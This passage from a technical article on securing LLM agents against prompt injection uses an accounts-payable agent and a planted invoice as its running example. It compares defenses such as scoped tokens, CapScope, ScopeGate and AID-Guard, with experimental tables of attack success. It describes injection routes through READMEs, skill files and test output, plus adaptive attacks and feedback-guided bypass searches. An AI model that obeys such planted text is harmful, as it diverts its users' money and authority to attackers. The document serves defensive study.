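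These drafts therefore give the API no standard way to apply the rule that a payee may not come from email. A less prominent proposal may include one, since *AIP* lists four agent-identity drafts submitted to the IETF in early 2026 alone. A company that runs both the agent and the API could add a private field for taint, but it would have to update every API that relies on the field. Raut requires services to ignore any field inside `agentic_ctx` that they don't recognize, so an API that hadn't been updated would still make the payment.

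### What the identity layer lets through

The table shows how the example token fares against different attempts to misuse it.

| Attempt | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a copied token from another computer | No signature from the agent's key | Refused |
| Someone reuses last week's token | It has expired | Refused |
| The agent tries to add a new supplier | The scope covers only invoice payments | Refused |
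| The agent tries to pay on a colleague's behalf | The token names a different employee | Refused |
| A calendar agent tries to pay an invoice | The server will not issue it a payment token | Refused |
| The accounts-payable agent pays the attacker's account | Right agent, right user, within scope | Allowed |

The refusals stop an attacker from turning a hijacked calendar agent into a payment agent, and stop the accounts-payable agent from using authority that the employee doesn't have. In Hardy's story, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite a file that the user had no right to modify. Delegation fixes that version of the confused deputy problem by making clear whose authority each call relies on.

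In the last row, however, the attacker uses authority that the employee does have. She is allowed to pay invoices, and she delegated that task to this agent. The token records both facts accurately, so stronger signatures or shorter lifetimes wouldn't help.

### Tying a token to the agent's intent

One could object that the example token is too broad, and that fewer planted calls would fall within scope if the company limited it to the exact task. Goswami compares a scope to permission to enter a building, and an intent to permission for one errand inside it. Agentic JWT, the protocol from the 2025 preprint, is designed to include the intent in the token. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) develops Agentic JWT into a detailed Internet-Draft.

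The company first registers the agent with the authorization server. The agent's identity is its checksum, a hash of its system prompt, tools and configuration. The company can also register a workflow, such as reading the invoices, preparing the payments, getting approval and paying.

When the agent needs to make a call, a library inside its process recomputes the checksum and requests a token for the current step. The server compares this checksum with the registered one. If the company has enabled workflow checks, the server also confirms that the required earlier steps are complete, including any approval. It then issues a token that lasts about five minutes and names the agent, the workflow, the step and the agent's public key.

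This would stop an agent whose system prompt someone had altered after registration. It would also stop a hijacked agent from making payments while it was supposed to be reading invoices. The separate keys keep agents in the same process from using one another's tokens.

But the "intent" in the token is a procedure the company registered in advance, not what the employee wants on this occasion. The attacker's email reaches the model as a tool result, so the registered prompt and its checksum stay the same. The agent follows the workflow in order and, at the payment step, pays the attacker with a valid token. The approval step helps only if the approver notices that the account is wrong.

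Goswami concedes part of this problem, noting that prompts often contain placeholders that the software fills with user input or tool results, and that these legitimate changes are hard to distinguish from injections. The preprint describes a way to allow such changes while rejecting injections, but Goswami says the method still needs testing across real-world situations.

Several protections also depend on settings or on accurate reporting by the client. Workflow checks are off by default. When they are on, the server reads the list of completed steps from the agent's request, so it relies on the client library to report them accurately. The default checksum covers each tool's name, description and parameters but not its code, so someone could change what `pay_invoice` does without changing the agent's identity.

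The 2025 preprint reports that a prototype blocked "100 %" of threat requests, but it defers the full experimental results to a later journal paper, so the figure has no published evidence behind it yet. The 2026 draft expires on 29 December. The IETF listed Goswami's first version of *Secure Intent Protocol* (2025) as an individual draft with no publication stream.

### An experiment with task-bound authority

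*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) reports experimental results for CapScope, a related design that gives each agent in a group its own permissions. The host program keeps a separate permission table for each agent, rather than using tokens, and checks every tool call against it. The experiment still bears directly on the reply above, because it compares authority limited to a task with authority limited to one agent's part of that task.

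CapScope determines what access a task needs before any agent reads untrusted text. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. It predicts which files the agents must read or change and which commands they must run. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a limit on the agents' permissions that later text can't raise.

When the coordinating agent hands out a subtask, it requests permissions for the agent that will do the work. The host grants only those that fit under the ceiling. Each permission is an effect (read, write or execute) with a condition $\varphi$ on the arguments. A requested permission with condition $\varphi'$ fits under an existing one for the same effect if

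$$\forall a:\ \varphi'(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(a)$$

The new permission may allow only arguments that the old one already allowed. For example, permission to write anywhere in the source folder can be narrowed to permission to write one file, but it can't be widened again.

Bouras and colleagues give the example of a group of coding agents that must fix failing tests. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted a test file that prints a notice that a signing key has changed and must be replaced with the attacker's. The agent running the tests acts on the notice and tries to write the attacker's key into a source file. A policy for the whole task would allow this, because the repair requires changes to source files. CapScope blocks the write, because only the editing agent may write.

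The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. Four agents worked on each repair: a coordinator, a test runner, an editor and a verifier. The researchers planted instructions in five places: a README, an instruction file that loads automatically, a skill file, a source comment and the test output. The instructions asked an agent to run a project utility or write to a project file. These actions looked plausible but weren't needed for the repair. Each condition had 75 runs, three for each combination of project and location, all on qwen3.5-flash. The attack column counts executed actions, which the researchers confirmed from traces on disk.

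| Condition | Attacks executed | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped because it covered obvious dangers, such as reading secret files, while the planted actions looked like ordinary project work. Limiting authority to the task reduced successful attacks by about 30%. Dividing that authority among the agents prevented most of the remaining attacks, and the agents completed as many repairs as they did under the shared policy.

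Under CapScope, agents still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the host allowed it in only three, so the improvement came from the host blocking the action rather than from a more suspicious model. If the model is assumed to be compromised, 3 in 34 is more relevant than 3 in 75, because no agent tried the attack in the other runs.

All three successful attacks came through the automatically loaded instruction file. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining attacks to two causes. Sometimes the system grants more access than a subtask needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. In other cases, planted text influences how the coordinator describes a subtask, and the host grants permissions based on that description. The attacker can then influence which permissions an agent receives, but only within the ceiling.

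CapScope's main drawback was that it took more than twice as long on average as the unrestricted agents. Its median time was 208 seconds, but five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the average. Agents often tried again after a refusal, and 27 of the 34 runs with a planted proposal contained repeated attempts. CapScope also failed to complete seven repairs. In two of them, the initial prediction had left out a write permission that the repair required.

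The experiment used fixed attacks, small projects and one model. An adaptive attacker who knew how the company divided the work would target the agent that already had the necessary permission. The experiment provides little evidence about that kind of attack, because the task required none of the planted actions. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope can't prevent an injection from misusing authority that the agent reading it legitimately holds.

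### How narrow can a payment token be?

The company could copy this design by splitting the accounts-payable agent into one agent that reads email and another that pays, much as CaMeL separates its quarantined model from its planner. But the paying agent would still get the payee and the amount from the reading agent. If the reading agent passes on the attacker's account number with the rest of the invoice, the paying agent would send it to the API with a valid token.

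A narrower token could close this route if someone other than the agent chose the payments. Suppose the employee selects twelve invoices in the company's purchasing system before the agent opens any email. The authorization server could write those twelve payees and amounts into the token, and the API could check each call against them. A payment of $4,800 to an unknown account would fail. An injection could at most reorder the twelve payments, or repeat one if the API doesn't check for duplicates.

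As with IntentCap's leases, the instruction "pay this week's invoices" alone doesn't provide such a list. If an invoice has no matching purchase order, its payee and amount appear only in the email, so a token that names them is no more trustworthy than the email.

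## Checking each call at the target API

The agent's token covers invoice payments in general, including one to the attacker. A check at the payment API, or just before it, can still stop that payment, because by then the software has the actual payee and amount and can compare them with the company's rules.

Mellafe Zuvic separates two decisions that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent may use. For example, the company may give the accounts-payable agent `pay_invoice` but no tool for adding suppliers. Per-call authorization determines whether a specific call may go ahead with its argument values. An agent with `pay_invoice` still needs permission to pay 4,800 dollars to a particular account.

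Developers can also mistake a format check for authorization. The schema that describes `pay_invoice` to the model sets the format of each argument, so the runtime will reject a call that gives "lots" as the amount. But the attacker's real bank account number will pass this check. In Mellafe Zuvic's example, `acct_ATTACKER_999` is as well formed as `acct_MERCHANT_001`. Only a separate record, such as the list of verified suppliers, can show which account the company has agreed to pay.

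### ScopeGate and the planted invoice

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, an open-source gate that makes this decision in ordinary code without a language model. The company writes a policy for each tool, which for the invoice example might be:

```text
tool: pay_invoice
  payee:            must be a verified supplier
  amount:           0 to 5,000 dollars
  idempotency key:  required
```

When the model proposes a call, the gate goes through five stages:

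1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. A misspelled tool name fails here.
2. **Allowed values.** Each restricted argument must match an entry on its list.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number within the limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Trusted software must have supplied an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended payment so that the service can recognize a retry.
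5. **Default deny.** The gate allows only calls that pass every stage, and it treats any error as a refusal.

The planted call passes the first stage but fails the second because the attacker isn't a verified supplier. A genuine invoice for $3,000 passes all five stages. One for $12,000 fails because it exceeds the ceiling, so an employee would have to pay it herself.

The wording of the ceiling rule matters. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. Ordinary greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN come out false, so a rule that refuses any amount above 5,000 doesn't refuse NaN. The corrected gate allows an amount $a$ only if

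$$\mathrm{finite}(a) \ \wedge\ 0 \le a \le 5000$$

ScopeGate checks each call separately. Ten payments of 4,800 dollars to a verified supplier would each pass, since the published procedure keeps no running total. ScopeGate also checks only that an idempotency key is present, so the payment service must detect reused keys.

### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

The supplier list is an out-of-band policy, meaning neither the model nor the content it reads can change it. If the model could decide which suppliers count as verified, an injection that corrupted the call could also corrupt the check.

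Mellafe Zuvic applies this requirement strictly. No model output may feed into the policy at any stage, including when the company first drafts it, and the policy must stay fixed throughout a conversation. If the company used another language model to read emails from new suppliers and add them to the list, an attacker could pose as a supplier one week and send an invoice the next. ScopeGate would then pay the attacker, even if its code had no faults.

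A rule in the agent's system prompt offers no such protection, because the model may not follow it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS security specialists. They recommend limiting the agent's data access through the company's existing permission system, so that the agent can't retrieve a record its user couldn't open. They say the most critical pattern for securing agents is default deny at the point of tool invocation, and suggest policy engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent to apply it at scale. This guidance is expert judgment, not a measurement, but it agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's design.

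### Framework, gateway or service

The company can run the check inside the agent's framework, in a gateway between its agents and the services they use, or in the payment service itself.

| Location | What the check can use | How a call might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | Arguments, the user's session and taint labels | Other code in the application calls the API directly |
| Gateway | Arguments of calls from many agents | An agent has the credentials and network access to reach the service directly |
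| Payment service | Arguments and current records, such as which invoices the company has already paid | Only through a fault in the service or another route to the money |

Mellafe Zuvic argues that the gate's location doesn't affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through it. To meet that condition in a small local test system, Tong, Dai and Guo (*AID-Guard*, 2026) had to classify 39 possible routes, including credentials, endpoints and processes. Their prototype confirms that the listed routes are under control, but it can't discover routes missing from the list.

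Checks in the payment service are the hardest to bypass, but the service receives no taint labels unless the caller sends them. A company that owns the service could enforce the supplier list and ceiling there and keep the rule about email in the framework. If an outside firm runs the service, the company may have to put all its own rules in the framework or a gateway.

### What three agent toolkits check by default

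Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of the public code for LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, looking for a mandatory check on argument values after the model proposes an action and before the action runs. The first three are general frameworks for building agents, while the Stripe toolkit connects agents to Stripe's payment services.

| Software | Default controls | What happens to the argument values |
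|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool must exist, and the framework usually validates the format of its input | The framework passes them to the tool; callbacks can observe the call, but their return values can't block it |
| LlamaIndex | The tool must exist | The framework passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions and the permissions of the API key | The toolkit forwards values such as the amount, customer and redirect URL |

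None of them authorizes individual calls by default. Mellafe Zuvic presents this as a design that leaves authorization to developers, not as a newly discovered vulnerability. Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain offers optional middleware for human approval. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may apply further rules.

In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed malicious output with a tool call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default path made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate refused the same call, and the tool never ran.

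How much this matters depends on how often models propose such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. Cheaper models suited to high-volume work proposed it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. These figures count actions that the models proposed in a sandbox.

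### How far the ScopeGate tests go

The static test used 48 calls designed to bypass the gate. They included invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names, wrong data types, strange amounts and missing idempotency keys. The corrected version of ScopeGate allowed none of them.

In the 40-round adaptive test mentioned earlier, ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized attempts by the attacking model, GLM-5.2. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the two calls ScopeGate allowed were harmless. In a separate test of ten legitimate calls, it refused none.

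None of the 29 attempts succeeded, but even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The procedure's simplicity is probably better evidence, since a reviewer can read the code and see that an account outside the list will fail.

Mellafe Zuvic, the sole author, both built the gate and designed its tests, and lists outside red-teaming as future work. The NaN fault shows how easily a developer can overlook a gap in a short rule. The tests also measured only whether forbidden calls got through, not how much harm an attacker could do with permitted ones.

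### Permission for one payment

A permanent supplier list allows more than any single task needs. An injected email could make the agent pay a verified supplier whom the company doesn't owe anything this week. Several newer systems therefore create a capability for each task, which restricts the arguments the agent can pass and how many times it can make the call.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives these capabilities from the user's request. A language model reads the request and a reviewed set of tool definitions, but no untrusted content, and lists the calls the task will need. For each argument, it specifies one of three rules: the value must match the request or a trusted record, the value must come from a particular field of a particular tool's output, or the agent may choose the value freely. Ordinary code then checks every proposed call against these rules.

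Suppose a user authorizes one payment of 100 dollars to BillPay, and a poisoned tool result makes the agent propose paying 100 dollars to Mallory instead. The tool and amount match the authorization, but the recipient doesn't, so the monitor blocks the call. It would also block a second payment to BillPay, because the capability covers only one.

Li and colleagues measured how much the argument rules contribute on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks that includes poisoned tool results and poisoned memory. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, attackers reached their goal, measured by executed actions, in 45.4% of cases without a defense and 5.1% with ToolFence. Removing only the argument rules raised the rate to 24.0%.

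When a task needs a call that the initial list omits, ToolFence asks a second, isolated language model, the reviewer, whether to grant it. Without these extra grants, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over many records so that a harmful step looks like a normal part of the work. Attacks there succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-Max and 38.3% with Llama, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defense. Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the reviewer approving permissions that were too broad. Mellafe Zuvic's strict rule would exclude both of ToolFence's language models from the policy.

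### Signed tokens for single calls

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed token for each approved call. In its banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the recipient must appear in trusted context, such as the user's request. AgentCap issues a token only after examining the call's proposed arguments, unlike the access tokens in the previous section, which authorize a kind of operation in advance.

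The token specifies the action and the resource but not the recipient. The design therefore seems to depend on its trusted wrapper, the software between the agent and its tools, to forward the same recipient it checked.

AgentCap also limits repeated attempts. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score after every refusal or other anomaly:

$$0.8 \rightarrow 0.56 \rightarrow 0.392 \rightarrow 0.274$$

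By default, the agent loses its write permissions after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third. An attacker could presumably stop the company's payments by sending emails that make the agent propose three forbidden calls.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the rate of executed attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary. They wrote the policies by hand from the tool definitions and the benchmark's task descriptions, and finalized them before the test.

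### From approval to the actual payment

An approved payment can still go wrong. Someone might change the payee between the check and the transfer, or the payment service might complete the transfer but fail to send a reply. If the runtime then treats the payment as failed and issues a new permission, the supplier may receive the money twice.

Tong and colleagues designed AID-Guard to keep one approval tied to at most one effect. For the accounts-payable agent, the process would run roughly as follows:

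1. The user approves an exact request, and the gate links it to the current session.
2. The gate reserves one use and issues a capability for it.
3. The component that holds the payment credentials claims the capability, which nobody can then claim again.
4. Just before payment, the software checks that the request hasn't changed and that any conditions on the service's current records still hold.
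5. If the reply goes missing, the reservation stays in place until the service confirms the outcome.

The system can issue a replacement only after the service confirms that no payment occurred and blocks late delivery of the original request. For a reservation $r$, the intended guarantee is

$$|\mathcal{E}(r)| \le 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}(r)$ is the set of effects charged to that reservation, including any from a replacement. The guarantee depends on the payment service supporting these steps. In 210 trials with Stripe's test system, covering retries, conflicting requests and duplicate deliveries, every outcome matched the researchers' prediction.

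These checks slowed the prototype from 2.9 seconds for a typical call without the guard to 6.8 seconds with it. In an ablation, removing the check just before payment let altered requests through, but removing the single-use limit caused no additional effects. The provider's own protection against duplicates was still working, so the test couldn't measure what the limit adds where a provider has no such protection.

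### Natural injection and a compromised proposer

Tong and colleagues used AgentDojo to test AID-Guard against prompt injection in two ways. In the natural test, a model read planted instructions and could follow or ignore them. In the full-compromise test, the researchers submitted the attacker's calls directly, without a model. The table counts unsafe effects, meaning executed actions that achieved the attacker's goal.

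| Test | Without a defense | With AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Natural injection, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Natural injection, Qwen3 Max | 7 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Attack calls submitted directly | 44 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

The DeepSeek result provides almost no evidence about the guard, since only one attack succeeded without it. Even spotlighting reduced DeepSeek's unsafe effects to zero, and the agent completed 41 of 48 harmless tasks with it, compared with only 20 with AID-Guard.

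The full-compromise test is much more informative. AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate calls, so it wasn't just refusing every call. In an intermediate test, the researchers gave Qwen3 Max the attack sequences and asked it to make the calls. Spotlighting allowed unsafe effects in 29 of 44 cases, and AID-Guard in none.

The researchers built AID-Guard's list of approved calls from the benchmark's reference solutions, which gave it an important advantage in these tests. The results show that the gate can enforce a correct policy, but not that a company could write one for a request like "pay this week's invoices".

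### An adaptive attack on an out-of-band defense

Adaptive attackers broke most of the text-based defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) later examined whether a check outside the model would resist such attacks better. It tested Progent, which compares each tool call with explicit rules. The comparison is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and may widen them after reading tool results.

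The attack targeted that weakness by describing the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval, to get the rule-writing model to permit it. Both the agent and the rule writer were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers ran the experiment three times on AgentDojo, using eight user tasks from each of three suites. The figures below are averages, and the attack rates count executed actions.

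| Suite | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the reassuring wording also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. If so, the result would be a sign of a weak attack as much as of a strong defense. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack dropped from 45% to 27%.

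The experiment covered one defense, one small model and one handwritten attack template. It did not include automated attack optimization or attacks that use only permitted actions. The results have not been peer reviewed, and the researchers work at LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools based on the same approach.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reports a less reassuring result for CaMeL. On part of Agent Security Bench, an attack that repeatedly improved its instructions raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%. The rate against the undefended agent rose from 41% to 86.25%, so CaMeL still prevented most of the harm. The rate against APEX stayed at zero, but its developers ran the test. These experiments suggest that checks outside the model are harder to defeat than text filters, but they don't justify assuming that attack success rates will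 stay near zero.

### What the arguments don't reveal

Suppose the agent also sends a weekly report to the finance director, and a planted email makes it include a false claim that a supplier has threatened legal action over an unpaid invoice. A gate can check the recipient against a list, but it has no reference for checking whether the claim is true.

*APEX* tries to narrow this gap by checking whether the agent used information that the task didn't call for. Before the agent reads certain untrusted values, the software replaces them with unique markers. If a marker turns up in a proposed call, the agent must have taken that value from a source the task didn't call for, so the software blocks the call. This works for values such as recipients and file paths. It doesn't help when the user asks the agent to reply to an email thread that includes the attacker's message, because the task permits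 both the reply and its source. *APEX* leaves such cases to task-specific rules about content.

Tracing a value to the user's request doesn't always show that a call is safe, either. In one AgentDojo task that Li and colleagues used, the user's request itself gives the attacker's account as the new landlord's. ToolFence allowed those payments because the account came from the user. A company would need an independent record of the landlord's account to catch the fraud.

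Requests to follow instructions in an email or a file limit taint tracking. They also limit API checks, because no one can write the permitted arguments for these requests in advance.

### The cost of a complete policy

Exact policies block harmless tasks when the agent does something slightly unexpected. With AID-Guard, 38 harmless tasks failed even though they had succeeded without it. In 33 of them, the agent called an approved function with arguments that didn't match the policy. Tong and colleagues then tried a looser policy that accepted some variation and allowed three uses of each permission. The two models completed 22 and 26 of 48 tasks, up from 12 and 17 under the exact policy in the same round of tests, and no attack succeeded. But the researchers couldn't control the randomness in the models' choices, so some of the difference may be chance.

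Loose or incomplete policies let some attacks through. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao traced some of AgentCap's remaining attacks to arguments they hadn't restricted and data fields they hadn't labeled. The goal of other attacks was only to make the agent produce text, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

Rules can also conflict. AgentCap includes an analyzer that looks for such problems before deployment, and it found that no agent could ever use the tool for deleting a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule prohibited. The analyzer checks every pair of capabilities. For $n$ capabilities there are

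$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which gives 28 for the customer-service policy's eight capabilities and 55 for the banking policy's eleven. A company with 100 tools would have 4,950. Software can check that many pairs quickly, but someone who knows the business still has to decide which combinations are dangerous, and revise those decisions whenever a tool or a job changes.

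## What it means for an attack to need every layer to fail

A planted email moves money only if the taint rule, the token check and the payment API all let the resulting call through. The conjunction is this requirement that an attack pass every layer. To make it precise for fixed rules, such as a check against verified suppliers, one can list the calls that all the layers permit and see whether any are harmful. Estimating how likely the layers are to miss the same attack suits checks that sometimes make mistakes and rules that may contain undiscovered faults.

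### The calls that every layer permits

Assume a compromised model, so that the attacker can make the agent propose any call. Let $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ be the sets of calls that the injection, identity and target-API layers permit. The attacker can cause only the calls that belong to all three:

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap A_3$$

If $H$ is the set of harmful calls, the system is safe when

$$A \cap H = \varnothing$$

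Any harmful calls that remain in $A$ are the residual. A "call" includes its arguments, the labels on its values and the token attached to it, because the layers check all three.

The table applies the running example's rules to five payments an attacker might want. The employee has asked the agent to pay this week's invoices.

| Proposed payment | Injection layer | Identity layer | Target-API layer |
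|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 dollars to the attacker's account | Refuses | Permits | Refuses |
| 3,000 dollars to a verified supplier, on a colleague's behalf | Permits | Refuses | Permits |
| 12,000 dollars to a verified supplier | Permits | Permits | Refuses |
| 900 dollars to a verified supplier, with the account number copied from an email | Refuses | Permits | Permits |
| 4,800 dollars to a verified supplier for 3,000 dollars of work | Permits | Permits | Permits |

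None of these payments is refused by all three layers. Two layers refuse the payment to the attacker, so a fault in one of them would not be enough to lose the money. But only the token check stops the payment on a colleague's behalf, and only the ceiling stops the 12,000-dollar one, so a single failure is enough for either attack to succeed. An attack has to defeat all three layers only if all three would have refused it. All three would refuse the payment to the attacker if the employee had asked for a summary of her inbox, because the agent would then have no token for payments.

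The inflated invoice is the attack that remains, because the supplier is on the list, the employee delegated the payment, and the amount is allowed to come from email and is below the ceiling. The supplier gains 1,800 dollars. A better detector or a model that is harder to fool wouldn't change this, because the calculation already assumes that the attacker controls the model.

To close the gap, the company needs a new fact, such as the agreed price recorded in a purchase order. Tightening the existing rules would not help, nor would adding a fourth layer that checks the facts they already use. If an honest supplier sent an invoice for 4,800 dollars of work, the agent would propose the same payment with the same labels and token. Any rule that relies only on those facts must treat the honest and inflated invoices alike.

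Looking at one call at a time can also miss harm, as with the ten 4,800-dollar payments that ScopeGate would allow one by one. To rule this out, the sets would have to contain whole sequences of calls, and at least one layer would need a weekly limit.

The set argument doesn't depend on the layers failing independently. A new layer that can only refuse calls can't enlarge $A$, but it may refuse calls that the company needs.

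### The chance that every layer misses

Real layers contain faults. A detector misjudges an email, an employee endorses the wrong document, or a developer writes a ceiling rule that lets an undefined amount through. Let $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ be the events that the injection, identity and target-API layers fail to stop an attack. The chance that the attack succeeds is

$$P(F_1)\; P(F_2 \mid F_1)\; P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)$$

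The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle factor is the share of attacks that pass the identity layer among those that passed the injection layer. This may be very different from the share of all attacks that pass the identity layer.

Suppose the injection layer misses 10% of attacks on average, the identity layer 20% and the API 5%. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of success |
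|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.001 |
| The relation between the failures is unknown | No more than the smallest miss rate | Up to 0.05 |
| A common cause defeats all the layers 1% of the time, and they otherwise fail independently | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 | About 0.011 |
| The call is within the token's scope, and the other two layers fail independently | 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |

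If the three layers fail independently, an attack has a one in a thousand chance of getting past all of them. If they don't, the rate could be 50 times as high, because every attack that got past the API controls might also get past the other two layers, which would then add no protection. The rate could also be zero, if no attack got past all three. The average miss rates alone don't show where in this range a system lies.

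A common cause is one fault or condition that makes several layers fail together, such as a stolen administrator account that can edit the taint rules, the token settings and the supplier list. Even if the chance of this is only 1%, it accounts for most of the risk. If the company made each layer ten times better, the chance of all three failing independently would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the total risk would stay just above 1%. The company would reduce the risk more by dividing the administrator's powers.

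An average miss rate can mislead, as the in-scope calculation shows. An identity layer might miss 20% of attacks because it stops every call outside the token's scope and none inside it. An attacker who knows this will propose only calls within scope, such as the payment to the attacker's account, so the identity factor becomes 1.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through a similar calculation for an insurance company's assistant. In their model, filtering both the user's prompt and the assistant's output reduces the success rate of injections typed by the user from 40% to 6%. The prompt filter doesn't receive retrieved documents, so it only reduces the success rate of instructions hidden in them from 80% to 76%. Adding the output filter then lowers that rate to 42%, and adding a quarantined model lowers it to 4.2%. Darapaneni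 and colleagues chose these rates for illustration, so they don't show how well any real product works.

In their model, the two filters together also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. Each extra layer stops a share of the attacks that got past the others, but it adds its own false refusals. If three layers each refused a different 2% of legitimate payments, the agent would fail to make 6% of the payments it should.

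### Repeated attempts and feedback

An attacker with one chance in a thousand can send a thousand emails. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The same effect lies behind the gap between single and repeated attempts in the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned earlier.

Treating each attempt as a new chance of success is realistic for a model that follows an injected instruction in some wordings but not in others. It is less realistic for a check against a supplier list, which returns the same result every time. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that defenders still need probabilities for fixed systems because they don't know which flaws a system contains. The probability then expresses how strongly someone believes that a flaw exists.

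This changes the result for repeated attempts. Suppose the API's 5% miss rate means a 5% chance that its code has a flaw the attacker can use every time. The first email still has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the flaw exists, at least one of a thousand emails will almost certainly succeed, because each has a 2% chance of getting past the other two layers. If it doesn't, they will all fail. The overall chance of success after a thousand attempts is about 5%, not 63%.

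The company has less reason to be pleased if the flaw does exist, because the attacker can use it for payment after payment until someone fixes it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat the time until the first successful intrusion separately from the period after it, when intruders may exploit the same flaw intensively.

Feedback helps the attacker even more than persistence. Suppose the agent replies to a planted email with "We can't pay this account because it isn't on our verified supplier list." If the API runs its check last, the attacker learns that the call passed the other two layers. An attacker who can keep the parts of the attack that worked can then search for one bypass at a time. The expected number of attempts is

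$$\frac{1}{0.1} + \frac{1}{0.2} + \frac{1}{0.05} = 10 + 5 + 20 = 35$$

Without feedback, the attacker must get past all three layers in the same attempt, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. Similarly, a three-digit combination lock has 1,000 combinations, but if it clicked whenever a digit was right, a thief would need at most 30 tries.

In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, an attacker who has to guess a separate password for each of $N$ servers does about $N$ times as much work as for one. The efforts add instead of multiplying because the attacker can confirm each password separately. If all the servers share a back door, breaking into all of them takes little more effort than breaking into one.

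The figure of 35 favors the attacker because it assumes that the bypasses can be combined, when they may conflict. For example, a strange character that hides a payee's origin from the taint tracker might make the account number invalid at the API. The figure of 1,000 favors the defender because it assumes independence and no useful feedback. An outsider who can only watch for money to arrive is closer to the 1,000 case. Mellafe Zuvic's adaptive test of ScopeGate was closer to the 35 case, since it passed the reason for each refusal to the attacking model.

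The company can make the search harder by giving outsiders the same reply for every refusal and recording the reasons in its internal logs. It can also limit attempts, although an attacker may spread them over many email addresses.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers who used N-version programming had to determine whether they could reasonably assume that separately built software fails independently. In this method, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is the product of their failure rates, which can be extremely small.

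Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 student programmers, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

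Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

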